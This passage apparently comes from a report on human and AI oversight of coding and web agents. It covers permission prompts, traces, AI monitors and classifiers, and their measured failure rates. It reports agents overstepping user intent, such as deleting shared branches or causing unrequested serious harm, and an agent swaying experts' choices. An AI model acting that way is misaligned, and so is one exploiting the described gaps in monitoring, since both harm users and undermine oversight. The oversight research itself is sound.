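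Technical help can make an AI agent much more accurate. *Magentic-UI* (2025) reports tests of the Microsoft system of the same name, in which people and AI agents plan and carry out web tasks together. The tests, run in April and May 2025, used agents based on GPT-4o and 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web browsing and file handling. The system answered 30.3% of the questions correctly alone and 51.9% with help from a simulated user who had a human-written plan for solving each one.

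The system asked the simulated user for help in only 10% of the tasks, an average of 1.1 times in each. Even if help had turned every one of those tasks from a failure into a success, it would explain less than half of the 21.6-point gain. The user also gave feedback on plans and supplied the final answer in 18% of the tasks. Despite careful prompting, the user revealed the correct answer in 6% of the tasks in which the system produced its own answer.

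The GAIA questions were left intact, so the user contributed knowledge of how to solve them rather than missing instructions. A second simulated user had no extra information but ran on a more capable model, o4-mini, and raised the score to 42.6%. The experiment supports occasional help from someone who knows more than the agent, but it doesn't measure how well an agent can fill in incomplete instructions by asking questions.

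An agent can also get the correct result by a lucky guess. *EgoUseBench* (2026) reviews 78 successful runs by four models on tasks where the request could refer to more than one item on a website. In 69 runs, the agent picked the item while at least two readings were still open. In only three did it pick after an answer that settled which item was meant. A plain success rate counts lucky guesses as full successes, while the recovered share partly corrects for them by subtracting the success that agents achieve without asking.

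### Simulated users and real people

The simulated user in these experiments usually knows the missing detail, has nothing else to do and answers at once. The manager may not have decided whether a married couple counts as one customer, or may pick the first option at 3 a.m. just to stop the notifications. In terms of Cao's two-stage channel, the experiments assume that no information is lost in the operator's judgment. A high recovered share therefore shows that an agent can ask good questions and use the answers, but a real operator's answers might convey much less.

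Simulated users can also be worse than real ones. In PersonaCUABench, 78% of their answers added details that were not part of the task and 9% contradicted it. Runs with a contradictory answer scored 0.14 on average, compared with 0.29 for the others.

Tang and colleagues compared simulated users with real people. Nineteen participants played the operator in 79 sessions on 22 of the planning tasks, answering an agent based on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in their own words. The same agent also worked with an ordinary simulated operator.

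| | Real people | Simulated operator |
|---|---|---|
| First plans that nobody could carry out | 32.9% | 48.5% |
| Final plans that nobody could carry out | 7.6% | 6.1% |
| Replies to a wrong plan that left out the correcting fact | 43% | 7% |
| Average length of a reply | 24 characters | 35 characters |

After a wrong plan, people often said only that it was wrong, while the simulated operator nearly always explained why. But the agent's first plans were better when it worked with people, who revealed slightly more facts per reply. An ordinary simulated user may therefore overstate the value of some checkpoints and understate that of others. Tang and colleagues then built a simulated operator that imitates people's replies and leaves out the correcting fact 48% of the time. *MultiVerse* (2026), another benchmark, instructs its simulated user to be "lazy, passive" by default.

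The participants read the missing facts from notes, and the software told them whether each plan would work. The comparison therefore covers short and incomplete answers but not preferences that people are still forming. Magentic-UI came closer to studying such preferences by observing 12 people as they used the system to order a pizza, collect recipes and compare the prices of aquarium tickets. Seven edited the plan before the work started, usually to add personal preferences, and ten changed something while the system was running, though it didn't always adapt. When the system asked them to approve or refuse an action, four wanted a third option. The study has no success rates for comparison, so it can't show how fully the system carried out what these people wanted.

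Some benchmarks now use simulated users who reveal what they want gradually. In SWE-Interact, from Scale Labs, the user starts with a vague request, looks at the agent's work and adds requirements along the way. The best models solved about 50% of the tasks when they received all the requirements at once and 25% when they had to work with the simulated user. Asuka-Bench uses a similar loop for tasks that involve building websites.

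Even so, the complete goal in SWE-Interact exists from the start, and the simulated user only withholds it. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that very little open data exists on conversations between developers and coding agents, which makes it hard to check whether real users behave this way. When the manager decides how to treat households only after seeing the merged records, nobody could have written the full instructions beforehand. The recovered share is then undefined, because there is no full-instructions score to compare with. Researchers could instead have people bring their own tasks and compare how much of the finished work those people would change with and without questions from the agent.

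## People who inspect an AI agent's work at a checkpoint

When an agent doesn't ask about a choice, the operator has to notice the choice to correct it. The manager can object to deleting lapsed customers only if the checkpoint shows that the agent is about to delete them. Researchers have tested how well people spot problems in an agent's plan, in a single proposed action, in the record of a run and in the finished result. Most of these tests used problems with a known answer, so they measure whether people can notice a departure from a stated task. People must be able to do this before their response at a checkpoint can convey anything about a wish they never stated.

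### Plans that look right

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied 248 people supervising an agent on six everyday tasks, such as repaying a credit card, setting alarms and planning a trip to Japan. The agent wrote a numbered plan, then turned each main step into one action in a simulation. Depending on their group, participants could edit the plan, correct each action, do both or do neither. Three of the agent's six plans had flaws.

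The 127 people who couldn't edit the plans still rated whether they trusted them. On average, about 87% trusted a flawed plan to produce the correct outcome, and about the same share trusted a correct plan, so you couldn't tell from their ratings which plans had flaws. This comparison is slightly unfair to them, because one of the flawed plans usually worked anyway. But another failed every time, and about 84% trusted it. The user had asked to buy 10,000 euros and sell 5,000 dollars, and the plan put both trades into one step. Since the agent took only one action per step, it never made the second trade. Comparing the plan with the request wouldn't have revealed the flaw, because the plan listed both trades. To see it, people had to remember from the tutorial how the agent turned steps into actions.

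Editing improved some plans and damaged others. It raised the success rate on the currency task from zero to between 10% and 13%. On the alarm task, where the plan was already correct, editing cut the success rate from 95% to 75% when the agent then worked alone. Across all six tasks, the agent got 54% right with no help, 47% when people only edited plans, 53% when they only checked actions and 56% when they did both. These differences were not statistically significant.

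The plan for the Japan trip was correct, but the agent usually went on to pick an itinerary that didn't match the request. Nobody could have caught this mistake in the plan, because the itineraries didn't exist yet. The agent succeeded 6% of the time alone and 23% of the time when people could correct each action. Most people didn't correct the agent's choice even when they could see it.

The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, so its success rates are badly out of date. The results about readers may be less dated, since a newer model's plans are likely to look at least as plausible.

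### One dangerous command among many harmless ones

People can fail to refuse a dangerous command even in a permission prompt, which covers much less than a plan and might be easier to judge. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers in a coding study. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The AI classifier that approves or blocks commands in Anthropic's coding agent blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

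| | Classifier blocked the command | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, so adding their review to the classifier's would have helped very little.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. The decline looks like habituation. But testers approved roughly five out of six dangerous commands even early on, so long sessions explain only a small part of the problem.

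The testers were not working on their own projects, and developers who could lose their own files might read more carefully. The testers also knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, which could have made them more careful or more trusting of the setting. Anthropic was defending a product change, since it published the result while replacing permission prompts with the classifier as the default for most subscribers. It does not say how many harmless commands the classifier would have blocked in the same sessions, which is also needed to compare the classifier with permission prompts.

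Part of the difficulty may be that approval prompts often show too little. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that written plans and previews of file changes are the most informative, but that most approval prompts in deployed products show only a single-line raw command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine, but approving it allows any code the script contains to run. Of the 290 user reports analyzed in that paper, 31 involved prompts that showed a command but not its effect on the user's files.

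A clearly dangerous command is also easier to catch than a gap in the instructions, because anybody with the right knowledge can recognize it without knowing what the operator wants. The classifier can compare an action with the request. Anthropic describes how it stopped an agent that was asked to set up read-only billing access and was about to grant full administrative control. That comparison wouldn't protect the lapsed customers, because deleting them fits the manager's instruction.

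### Reading the record of a run

Many agents also produce a trace, a record of their steps that usually includes explanations and screenshots. A trace can show choices the agent made after the plan, and it gives each action some context. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of how well people use traces to find mistakes, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

In the first study, participants used Magentic-UI to run the pizza, recipe and aquarium tasks at the same time. Of the 31 attempts that finished, 16 ended with a wrong result. One participant read in the log that the agent had put three items in the cart and believed it, although the cart held two.

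The aquarium task went worst, with 10 wrong results out of 12. Participants wanted to know how much a family of four would save by buying annual passes instead of daily tickets for four visits. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three of the six people noticed, but none of them reached the correct answer.

Other choices in this task had no single correct answer. Ticket prices changed from day to day, and of the three people who noticed, one wanted the average, one the highest and one the weekend price. Prices also depended on whether the family lived in Washington State. The aquarium's site required residents to tick a box, and the agent left it unticked, assuming that the family lived elsewhere. Only two people noticed this, one because the system mentioned it and the other because they happened to be watching at that moment. On a children's museum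 website that listed every price on one page, the agent assumed that the family did live in the state. The agent's assumption thus depended on the website's layout, although every participant could have said immediately where the family lived.

People's ideas of a correct result also changed as they inspected the work. Five wanted to add items to their order after seeing the menu, and three asked for a different format from the one they had requested. One turned a pizza order into a comparison of several restaurants when the first restaurant's site caused problems. Another noticed that the agent had found only five of six tuna recipes and decided this was "probably good enough". Inspection was partly how these people worked out what they wanted, so a score against the original request would count some of their changes as errors by the agent.

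Participants found the traces long and repetitive, so the second study tested three kinds of summary. People judged answers the agent had already given to factual questions, and could open the full trace at any time. They could also reply that they had too little information, which counted as correct for some questions.

| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time per answer |
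|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 9 of 23 | 11 of 12 | 391 seconds |
| Short explanation linked to screenshots | 12 of 23 | 10 of 12 | 390 seconds |
| List of requirements and assumptions | 15 of 23 | 12 of 12 | 525 seconds |

People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process seemed reasonable. A flowchart encourages this reasoning because it shows a sensible sequence of steps but not how well the agent carried out each one. A list of requirements directs attention to the result instead. However, each summary came with its own questions, which may account for some of the difference.

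For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the list with the full trace. Each requirement had a green check mark if the agent had met it, a red cross if the evidence contradicted it, or a yellow question mark if it was unclear. Clicking a requirement or assumption led to the relevant part of the trace. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with an ordinary trace. Half of the answers were wrong. The second and third rows of this table are calculated from the paper's averages.

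| | Ordinary trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer (out of 7) | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (out of 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

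People caught errors faster with the new interface, but they didn't catch more. They also became more confident in the wrong answers they accepted. With the ordinary trace, they were less sure of those answers than of the right ones, and that doubt might lead someone to look again or ask a colleague. With the new interface, they were about equally sure of both. The size of this change is uncertain because people missed only 11 errors in each condition.

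The check marks may have contributed. The researchers prepared the list by hand from the agent's own account of its work, so if that account wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the list showed a green check mark beside it. A summary made this way can repeat the agent's mistake to the person who is supposed to find it.

The list of assumptions could be more useful for conveying intent than these scores suggest. Three participants disagreed with some of the assumptions and would have changed them if the task had been their own. But each benchmark question had only one accepted answer, so the study could not measure any benefit from letting people change the assumptions.

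### Judging only the result

Many people skip the trace and look at what the agent produced. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete Python programming tasks with a coding agent. Sometimes the agent's code was correct, sometimes it visibly failed the automatic checks, and sometimes it contained a defect that those checks didn't detect. Participants easily noticed the visible failures, but they often missed the undetected defects and were highly confident in the code. Some ran only generic checks that could not expose the defect, and others misinterpreted evidence of it.

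In 12 earlier interviews, most people judged an agent's work by whether the visible result seemed fine. One recalled that an invented citation "snapped me out of it" and led them to check more carefully. A specification gap rarely comes with such a warning. For example, the database would load normally without its lapsed customers.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that reviewing outputs alone cannot reliably catch agents' errors and that people need to supervise the work as it happens. The experiments with plans, prompts and traces suggest that earlier supervision is not enough either if people can't see the important choice. However, people who supervise earlier can still prevent an irreversible action.

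### The same choice at four checkpoints

The manager might encounter the plan to delete lapsed customers at any of these stages, but each would show a different part of it.

| What the manager inspects | What it could show | What it could leave hidden |
|---|---|---|
| The plan | The agent will "remove inactive accounts" | Which customers count as inactive |
| The permission prompt | A command will delete 41,200 rows | Who those customers are |
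| The full trace | The agent used a two-year cutoff | The cutoff may be one line among hundreds |
| The finished database | The remaining records are tidy | The missing customers leave nothing to look at |

It is easiest to change an agent's direction when reviewing its plan, but the agent may not have made the decisive choice yet. A permission prompt appears when the agent is about to take a specific action, though it may show only the command. The trace contains the most information but takes the most effort to read. Seeing the finished result helps people decide what they like, but it's a poor way to notice that something is missing.

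The percentages from these experiments aren't a fair way to rank the four, because people worked under different conditions. People distrusted about 13% of flawed plans, testers refused about 14% of dangerous commands, and people reading traces caught a little over half of the wrong answers. But the people reading traces knew their job was to find errors, half of the answers they saw were wrong, and they spent about four minutes on each. The testers met one bad command in the middle of other work. Pilots, who train for years, also often missed conflicts in what they had agreed to. In ordinary use, Anthropic's customers reject plans far more often than single actions. This may be because a plan gives people more to respond to, and plans may also deserve more objections.

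*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticizes oversight research for relying largely on controlled studies that use mostly artificial checking tasks and indirect measures. Nearly all the evidence here has these limitations. Participants had written neither the request nor the answer they checked against it, whereas the manager would know about the spring mailing and might recognize the problem from the words "inactive accounts" alone. The experiments could therefore underestimate how well operators notice when an agent's work differs from what they intended. They could also overestimate it, because operators at work have other things to do and aren't told that an error may be present.

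### Monitors that look for choices nobody raised

Another model could search the record for important choices and bring them to the operator's attention. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, built a benchmark called AgentMonBench to test such monitors. It has three parts, each with 100 examples from software projects:

- For SpecGAP, the researchers removed several requirements from a project's description but left the code that implements them. The monitor has to find important behavior that the description doesn't mention.
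- For SilentSwap, they left the description intact and changed five behaviors in the code, choosing changes that the existing tests didn't detect. The monitor has to find all five.
- FeedbackTrace uses records of real sessions with coding agents, cut off just before the user objected to something the agent had done. The monitor has to identify the decision behind the objection.

In an example of the last kind, which closely resembles the database job, an agent cleaning up after a session decides to delete saved data that the user wanted to keep.

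Eight models acted as monitors and read the original records of these sessions. Two other models then scored how closely each monitor's answer matched the decision behind the objection, on a scale from zero to one. The averages ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, even though the monitors' instructions stated that every record contained such a decision. Sun and colleagues also grouped each record by task, so that a monitor could read the user's request, the agent's actions and its report together. This raised the average for seven of the eight models, but the highest was still only 0.52. Six of the models ran with reasoning off and two with it set to low, so the scores probably understate what these models can do.

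A useful monitor must also stay quiet when there is nothing to report. The researchers gave three models 50 examples that called for an alert and 50 that didn't. These are the results with grouped records:

| Monitor | Alerts when a requirement was missing | False alerts when none was | Alerts before a user's objection | False alerts in other sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 76% | 22% | 94% | 84% |
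| Kimi K3 | 84% | 20% | 58% | 30% |
| GLM-5.3 | 80% | 16% | 54% | 16% |

All three monitors were much better at telling whether a description left something out than at predicting whether a user would object. A monitor can find a missing requirement by comparing the code with the description, but to predict an objection it needs some idea of what that particular user cares about, which the record may not contain.

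Even GLM-5.3, a fairly selective monitor, could produce mostly false alerts. If one session in ten contained a decision the user would object to, then in 100 sessions GLM-5.3 would correctly flag about five of those ten and wrongly flag about 14 of the other 90. Only about a quarter of its alerts would be useful, and operators might soon approve flagged sessions as automatically as they approve permission prompts.

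FeedbackTrace also includes only decisions that a user noticed and complained about, so it would omit a case where the agent deleted something valuable and nobody realized. Some of the complaints are about failures, so the scores reflect execution errors as well as gaps in what the agent knew about the user's intent.

Sun and colleagues then added their method to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and compared five pairs of runs with and without it. In one task, Codex had to choose the best settings for a program that sorts cases into two groups. The plan listed two measures, accuracy and recall (the share of the cases of interest that the program finds), but not which mattered more. Without the monitor, Codex never told the user that this choice was open. With it, Codex asked, and the user chose accuracy. One pair of runs can't show how often this would work, but it shows that a monitor can be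 useful without knowing what the operator prefers. This one only had to detect that the plan left the choice open and return it to the user before the work depended on it.

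## Usage records of deployed coding agents

Companies that run coding agents can record how people respond at checkpoints while working on their own projects, with their own files at risk. These records cover far more people than the experiments do, but they contain only what users typed and clicked. They therefore don't show a wish that a user never expressed, unless the user later objects to something.

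### An AI supervisor in daily use

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for permission before most changes and commands. In its auto mode, a second model called the classifier decides instead. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* divides the agent's actions into three groups:

- Reading and searching files changes nothing, so the agent can do it without a check. The same applies to most actions that the user has permitted in advance.
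- The agent can also edit files inside the project folder, because the user can review those edits later in the version history.
- Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision that errs toward blocking. If it flags an action, it then reasons through the case before deciding whether to block it. On 10,000 ordinary actions by agents working for Anthropic's employees, the quick check alone would have blocked 8.5%, and the two steps together blocked 0.4%.

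The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Anthropic left out the explanations so that they couldn't influence the classifier to approve something, and the tool output because an attacker could hide instructions in it. In tests, a version given only the commands missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things that users had clearly asked for.

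Under the classifier's instructions, anything the agent chose by itself counts as unauthorized until the user agrees to it. In an example adapted from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work in a software project), and the agent issued a command to delete branches from the shared copy of the project. The classifier should block this command because the request was vague, the deletion could not be undone, and the user may have meant only the branches on their own computer.

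The same rule might keep the lapsed customers' records from being deleted, even though deleting them fits the manager's instruction. A supervisor can block irreversible actions after a vague request without knowing about the spring mailing.

But the classifier is weakest at determining whether the user has agreed to an action. Anthropic tested it on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than the user wanted, and it missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as approved by the user. For example, a user's request to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposal to merge changes into a project) does not mention overwriting the shared version history, but the classifier could treat it as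 permission to do so.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to asking the user for permission, or stops if it is running without an interface. At a false-block rate of 0.4%, an agent would need about 5,000 ordinary actions to reach twenty mistaken blocks. The fallback should therefore happen mainly when an agent keeps attempting something the classifier blocks, or when the classifier keeps wrongly blocking the same kind of request.

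According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), auto mode began on March 24 as a preview for Team subscribers and became available to everyone on July 10. On August 14, it became the default for new sessions on Team and most individual plans, while Enterprise customers and developers using Anthropic's programming interface still had to choose it.

Auto mode has since become the default more widely. As of early December 2026, Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists it as the starting mode for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor from version 2.1.283 onward, no longer only on certain plans. *Claude Code Modes Compared* (Aleinikov, 2026) already described this wider default on September 28. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most of its Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team plans.

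Auto mode removes most permission prompts, but Claude Code's built-in tool for asking the user questions still requires an answer. Users can switch back to approving actions themselves, and organizations can turn auto mode off.

### Approving actions and rejecting plans

When Anthropic announced the August change, it reported that users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of Claude Code's plans. At those rates, the entropy formula gives a maximum of about 0.19 bits of information about what the user wants from an answer to a prompt, and about 0.96 bits from an answer to a plan.

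Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users approve by reflex, but a user who reads every prompt might approve nearly as many. Most single actions are like running a test or listing a folder's contents, and users usually have no reason to refuse them. Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

Figures from OpenAI support this second explanation. Its coding agent Codex normally works in a sandbox, a restricted environment where it can read files, edit a chosen folder and run local commands. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe a mode in which a separate AI agent reviews any action that would go outside the sandbox. They illustrate it with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI:

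| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| The action stayed in the sandbox and needed no review | 9,280 |
| The reviewer approved it | 713 |
| The reviewer refused it and Codex found a safer way | 4 |
| The reviewer refused it and Codex stopped to ask the user | 3 |

With manual approval, people would have received 720 prompts instead of three. The AI reviewer, which does not tire or click by reflex, approved 99% of what it reviewed. In a separate test, however, it refused 90.3% of invented cases in which an agent went too far. A high approval rate alone is therefore not evidence of inattention.

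Both explanations could be true. If one command in a thousand is dangerous, a user who catches every dangerous command and a user who misses them all will have almost the same approval rate. Researchers can tell these users apart only if they know which commands are dangerous, as in the experiment with 1,053 testers, most of whom approved a dangerous command.

Claude Code's users also refused commands about three times as often as OpenAI's reviewer did, though the comparison is rough because the two products ask about different actions. Users can refuse a harmless command because they would prefer another approach, whereas OpenAI's reviewer mainly looks for serious harm. Some of the 3% that users refused may therefore reflect preferences that a security check would ignore.

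Users may reject plans more often because they read them more carefully, but a plan also contains more to object to. If users would object to each choice in a plan 3% of the time, independently of the others, they would reject 39% of plans with about 16 choices (1 − 0.97^16 ≈ 0.39), even if they were equally attentive to plans and single choices. Sixteen separate prompts could convey up to 3.1 bits, compared with 0.96 for the single plan, but they would interrupt the user sixteen times. Some users also ask for a plan because they already expect to change it, which would raise the rejection rate.

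The 97% also covers only the prompts that people still see. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's terminal version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allowed any program in a language such as Python, and such a program can do nearly anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off entirely.

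Trębacz and colleagues found the same habit inside OpenAI, where a sizable minority of users allowed every command beginning with "python". One user had given Codex standing permission to start another copy of itself with the checks turned off. These permissions show that a user trusts the agent or is tired of approval prompts, but not what the user wants from a particular task.

According to OpenAI's documentation, the reviewer doesn't examine routine actions that the sandbox already allows. If the manager's customer database were a file in the agent's working folder, a local command could delete 41,200 customers from it without review. Claude Code would send the same command to its classifier unless an advance permission covered it.

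### Who decides what

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzes about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people, from October 2025 to April 2026. A model read each session, listed the meaningful decisions and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. Planning decisions were about what to do, which approach to take and what would count as finished. Execution decisions included which files to change and which commands to run. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

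This is roughly the division of labor that a checkpointed workflow aims for, but the percentages are based on the number of decisions, not their importance. They also depend on where planning ends and execution begins. The agent's two-year cutoff for inactive customers determines which customers it deletes, but the cutoff might appear only as a number in a database command, so a model could easily classify it as execution.

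A typical session had about four turns, each beginning with a message from the user. Claude took about ten actions per message on average, and sometimes more than 100. It took about eight when users made more than 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made more than 80% of the planning decisions.

The model also rated how expert each user seemed at the task. An accountant who had never used Python could count as an expert if they told Claude exactly which accounting rules a script must enforce. Anthropic counted a session as a verified success if there was firm evidence that the user had achieved their goal, such as passing tests or the user's confirmation.

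| | Novice | More experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Actions per message | 5 | 12 (experts) |
| Words written by Claude per message | 600 | 3,200 (experts) |
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate to expert) |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate to expert) |
| Troubled sessions abandoned without any code | 19% | 5–7% (everyone above novice) |

The success rates compare sessions that match on kind of work, estimated value, subject, month and the user's broad occupational group. Most of the improvement came between the novice and intermediate levels. Users from other professions did nearly as well as software engineers on tasks that produced code, so knowing the subject seemed to matter more than knowing how to program.

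One explanation is that people who understand a task put more of their intent into each message. They can state limits that a novice wouldn't think of, and they know what to ask Claude to check. If so, they would get more work from Claude per checkpoint because the specification gap is smaller.

But the ratings can't establish this, because the expertise and success scores came from the same transcripts. The model rated people as more expert if they corrected Claude more often than Claude corrected them, so a session that went well might make its user look more expert. Experts may also have caught more execution errors. Anthropic also could not see what happened after a session, so a session would still count as a success if the user discovered a month later that the script did the wrong thing.

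### Stepping in and being asked

As people use Claude Code more, they approve fewer individual actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let every action run without approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it about ten times.

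Anthropic interprets this to mean that experienced users move from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. This may be right, but the study compares people with different amounts of use. It included only accounts opened after September 19, 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have preferred to work this way from the beginning. They may also attempt harder tasks, which would require more interruptions.

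An interruption can convey more than a refusal, since the user can explain what to do instead. The records don't show whether users who didn't interrupt were watching. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, which means many users were probably still at the screen. The longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, and users are less likely to have watched those throughout.

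Claude also stopped by itself to ask questions. The study reports these questions by the difficulty of the task and not by the user's experience. On the most complex tasks, Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and it asked more often than users interrupted. Anthropic grouped the reasons in samples of 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns. These were the most common:

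| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To collect diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request missing passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
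| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

The first and third reasons for stopping account for 48% of Claude's stops, and both kinds of stop let users say what they want. Users changed the requirements in only 5% of interruptions. Some may have worked out what they wanted only after seeing some of the work, and others may have forgotten to mention something. Claude classified the reasons itself, and Anthropic cautions that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or fail to stop at the right moments.

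A user who picks one of the approaches Claude offers may be adopting Claude's preference. In *Who's Aligned to Whom*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 specialists in causal inference (working out causes from data) analyze a dataset with an AI coding agent. For each of four analytical decisions, a coin toss determined which of two defensible options the agent would favor. The specialists didn't know this and chose the option the agent favored 86% of the time.

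Without the agent's influence, the specialists would have chosen its option about half the time. Assuming the effect was the same for both options, the coin toss accounts for 0.42 bits of each one-bit choice, which leaves at most 0.58 bits for the specialists' own judgment and everything else. More than half of them still felt that the final recommendation was more their own than the agent's. When they justified their decisions, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

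The transcripts of such sessions could show a person making every important decision. Claude Code's users made 70% of planning decisions, but this figure may therefore overstate how much of the planning reflects what they wanted independently of the agent. Still, a user with no preference between two sound methods gives up little by following the agent's advice.

### Serious harm that nobody requested

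Anthropic also published the closest thing to a field measure of the specification gap. It studied Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model scored each session on two scales from zero to ten, one for the severity of any harm and one for how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. A seven for severity represented damage such as deleting rows from a live company database.

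When users approved actions manually, 6.3% of sessions contained serious harm (severity seven or higher) that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Auto mode also had a lower rate at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

This measure comes close to measuring the specification gap because it compares what the agent did with what the user asked for. But it also counts execution errors, such as deleting rows from the wrong table. It misses harm that fits a vague request, or that only the user could recognize. If the manager approved a plan to "remove inactive accounts" and the session never mentioned the spring mailing, the model might classify the deletion as requested.

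Users also chose their own mode, since auto mode was not yet the default. Anthropic recommends manual approval for sensitive work, so people working on live company systems may have chosen it more often. An agent can do serious damage much more easily there than in a practice project. Manual sessions could therefore have contained more serious harm even if users reviewed every action carefully.

The comparison also depends on how often the safety systems flagged each kind of session. If they flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, then 10,000 sessions of each kind would include 100 flagged manual sessions, about 6.3 of them with serious unrequested harm, and 300 flagged auto mode sessions, about 7.2 of them with such harm. Auto mode would then have the higher overall rate, as it would whenever its sessions were more than about 2.6 times as likely to be flagged. Anthropic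 doesn't report the flagging rates or the number of sessions the percentages are based on.

The result is still evidence against assuming that a person's approval makes an action safer. The harmful actions in the manual sessions happened even though people had the chance to refuse them. But the comparison doesn't establish that auto mode would reduce harm for the same people doing the same work. Anthropic could test this better by comparing all sessions from similar users shortly before and after the August change of default, including users who never chose a mode.

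Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI tools, agreed that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about auto mode's resistance to attacks.

### Reviewers who approve more and comment less

Outside these two companies, figures on how people respond at checkpoints are scarce. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examined 63 public papers and documents about AI agents, chosen for their technical detail. Of these, 37 clearly described how the system recorded or monitored the agent's actions, but only six clearly showed where the checkpoints were.

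Open-source projects provide another record, because anyone can see which pull requests they accept. This review happens after the agent has finished its work, and the reviewer is often not the person who gave the agent its task. *What 33,000 Agentic Pull Requests Reveal* (2026) lists merge rates of 82.59% for OpenAI's Codex, 59.04% for Claude Code and 43.04% for GitHub's Copilot. The differences narrow considerably when researchers compare similar tasks, because people give the agents different work. Projects accepted 82.1% of documentation changes but 66.1% of new features. A new feature requires the agent to guess more about what the project wants, but it is also harder to build correctly.

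Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, tracked how people reviewed agent-written pull requests as they gained experience. They used 11,429 reviews from 2025 by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten. They ordered the reviews by each person's experience and divided them into ten groups, from earliest to latest.

| | Earliest tenth of reviews | Latest tenth |
|---|---|---|
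| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

The approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points, and comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Yu and colleagues compared the first and second halves of each person's reviews and found that the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. About half of the reviewers became more approving, 28% became less so, and the rest didn't change.

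Approvals of agents' code may have risen because reviewers checked it less carefully or because the code improved. Companies updated all four of the main agents during 2025, and Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of the code's quality. They did rule out that the typical pull request had become smaller or that reviewers had become more lenient in general. Between January and June, approvals of human-written code in the same projects fell from 37.8% to 29.1% while approvals of agents' code rose, but better agents would also produce this pattern.

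Yu and colleagues favor habituation as the explanation because the reviewers who became more approving also tended to comment less. They argue that reviewers who had merely learned to trust an agent would have inspected its code as thoroughly as before. The drop in comments is weaker evidence than it seems, because a careful reviewer who finds nothing wrong has little to comment on. If the code had fewer faults, approvals would rise and comments would fall even if reviewers inspected it just as closely.

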